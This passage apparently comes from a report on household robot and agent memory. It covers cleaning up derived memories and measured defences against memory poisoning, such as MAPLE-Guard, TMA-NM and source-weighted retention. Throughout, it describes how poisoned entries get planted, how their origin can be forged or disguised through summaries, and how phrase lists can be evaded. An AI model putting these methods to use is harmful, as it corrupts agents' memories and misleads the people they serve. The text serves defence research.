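If 1 percent of sources are deleted at random, a memory derived from four sources has a 3.9 percent chance of losing at least one of them, and a memory derived from 130 has a 73 percent chance. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1 percent of the turns erased 3.8 percent of derived memories when the model wrote them from four turns at a time, and 73.0 percent when it summarised whole sessions. The score for answering questions fell from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn memories and from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, measured before the system wrote new summaries from the remaining text. A robot's memory would therefore be easier to clean up if the robot derived rules from small, separate groups of runs than if it rewrote its whole memory every night.

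An operator without such links could restore a copy of memory from before Monday. This removes the false record and the records derived from it, but also everything true the robot has learned since. It doesn't move the cutlery back from where the robot has put it. Even after a careful deletion, a plan or summary already in the model's context may still contain the mistake, so the operator has to clear that too.

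### Measured defences against poisoning

A survey of safety in embodied AI by Li and colleagues lists defences against memory poisoning, including tracking where each entry came from, separating memory into segments, and automatically expiring suspicious entries. The measurements below come only from software agents. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection failed to deal with memory poisoning.

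*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks a memory entry when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. A risk score combines eight warning signs, with 44 percent of the weight on the entry's source and history. At the first check, the system can reject the entry, quarantine it, mark it as unverified or accept it. Quarantine keeps the entry but makes it inactive, so an operator could restore it after a false alarm. The system calculates the score with fixed rules, without calling a language model, which should keep delays short.

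The researchers compared all four checks with a filter that used the same score only at retrieval. On tasks based on AppWorld, the defence succeeded in 88.4 percent of cases with all four checks and 65.0 percent with the filter alone. Retrieved poison caused damage at a rate of 0.1 percent with all four checks and 21.6 percent with the filter alone. Adding the system to PIGuard, an existing detector of injected instructions, raised defence success by 4.8 points on common-sense questions and 14.2 points on questions about long conversations.

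These results might be worse in a home, for two reasons. First, the attackers didn't know about the defence. Part of the score depends on lists of suspicious phrases, which an informed attacker could avoid. Second, the system learned from correct answers supplied by the benchmark. After each task, it raised the trust of every memory it had used by 0.03 if the task succeeded, or lowered it by 0.05 if the task failed. By this rule alone, a memory loses trust if fewer than 62.5 percent of the tasks that use it succeed. Accurate advice about a stubborn drawer could therefore lose trust because the robot often fails to open the drawer.

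Judging entries only by usefulness is a poor defence, because a planted entry can look very useful. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a small on-device memory that decides which entries to keep. Attacks succeeded 79 percent of the time when the memory ignored where entries came from, and never when it gave the source enough weight. That result held with two to fifteen poisoned entries, and the genuine entries stayed in memory. Among agents that shared memories, the same change cut successful attacks from 64 to 3 percent. But some attacks succeeded again when attackers forged an entry's origin to make it look like the agent's own.

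An agent can disguise where a record came from without anyone forging it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that when an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool that repeats the claim, or several planted entries that agree with each other, can also disguise its origin. The paper's defence, TMA-NM, ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin, and only explicit approval can raise that authority. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against TMA-NM. This defence depends on software that labels every origin correctly, which would be hard for a robot that reads notes, hears several people speak and sees screens.

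Strict rules about sources also block true information. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises an earlier defence, MemLineage, for never letting legitimate information from an untrusted source affect a sensitive action. In another study, described in the long-term memory survey, stronger penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy under attack but could also exclude true evidence. The drawer might contain broken glass, as the visitor's note warns. The robot could leave the drawer shut for now, ask a resident, and store the warning as a fact only if the resident confirms it.
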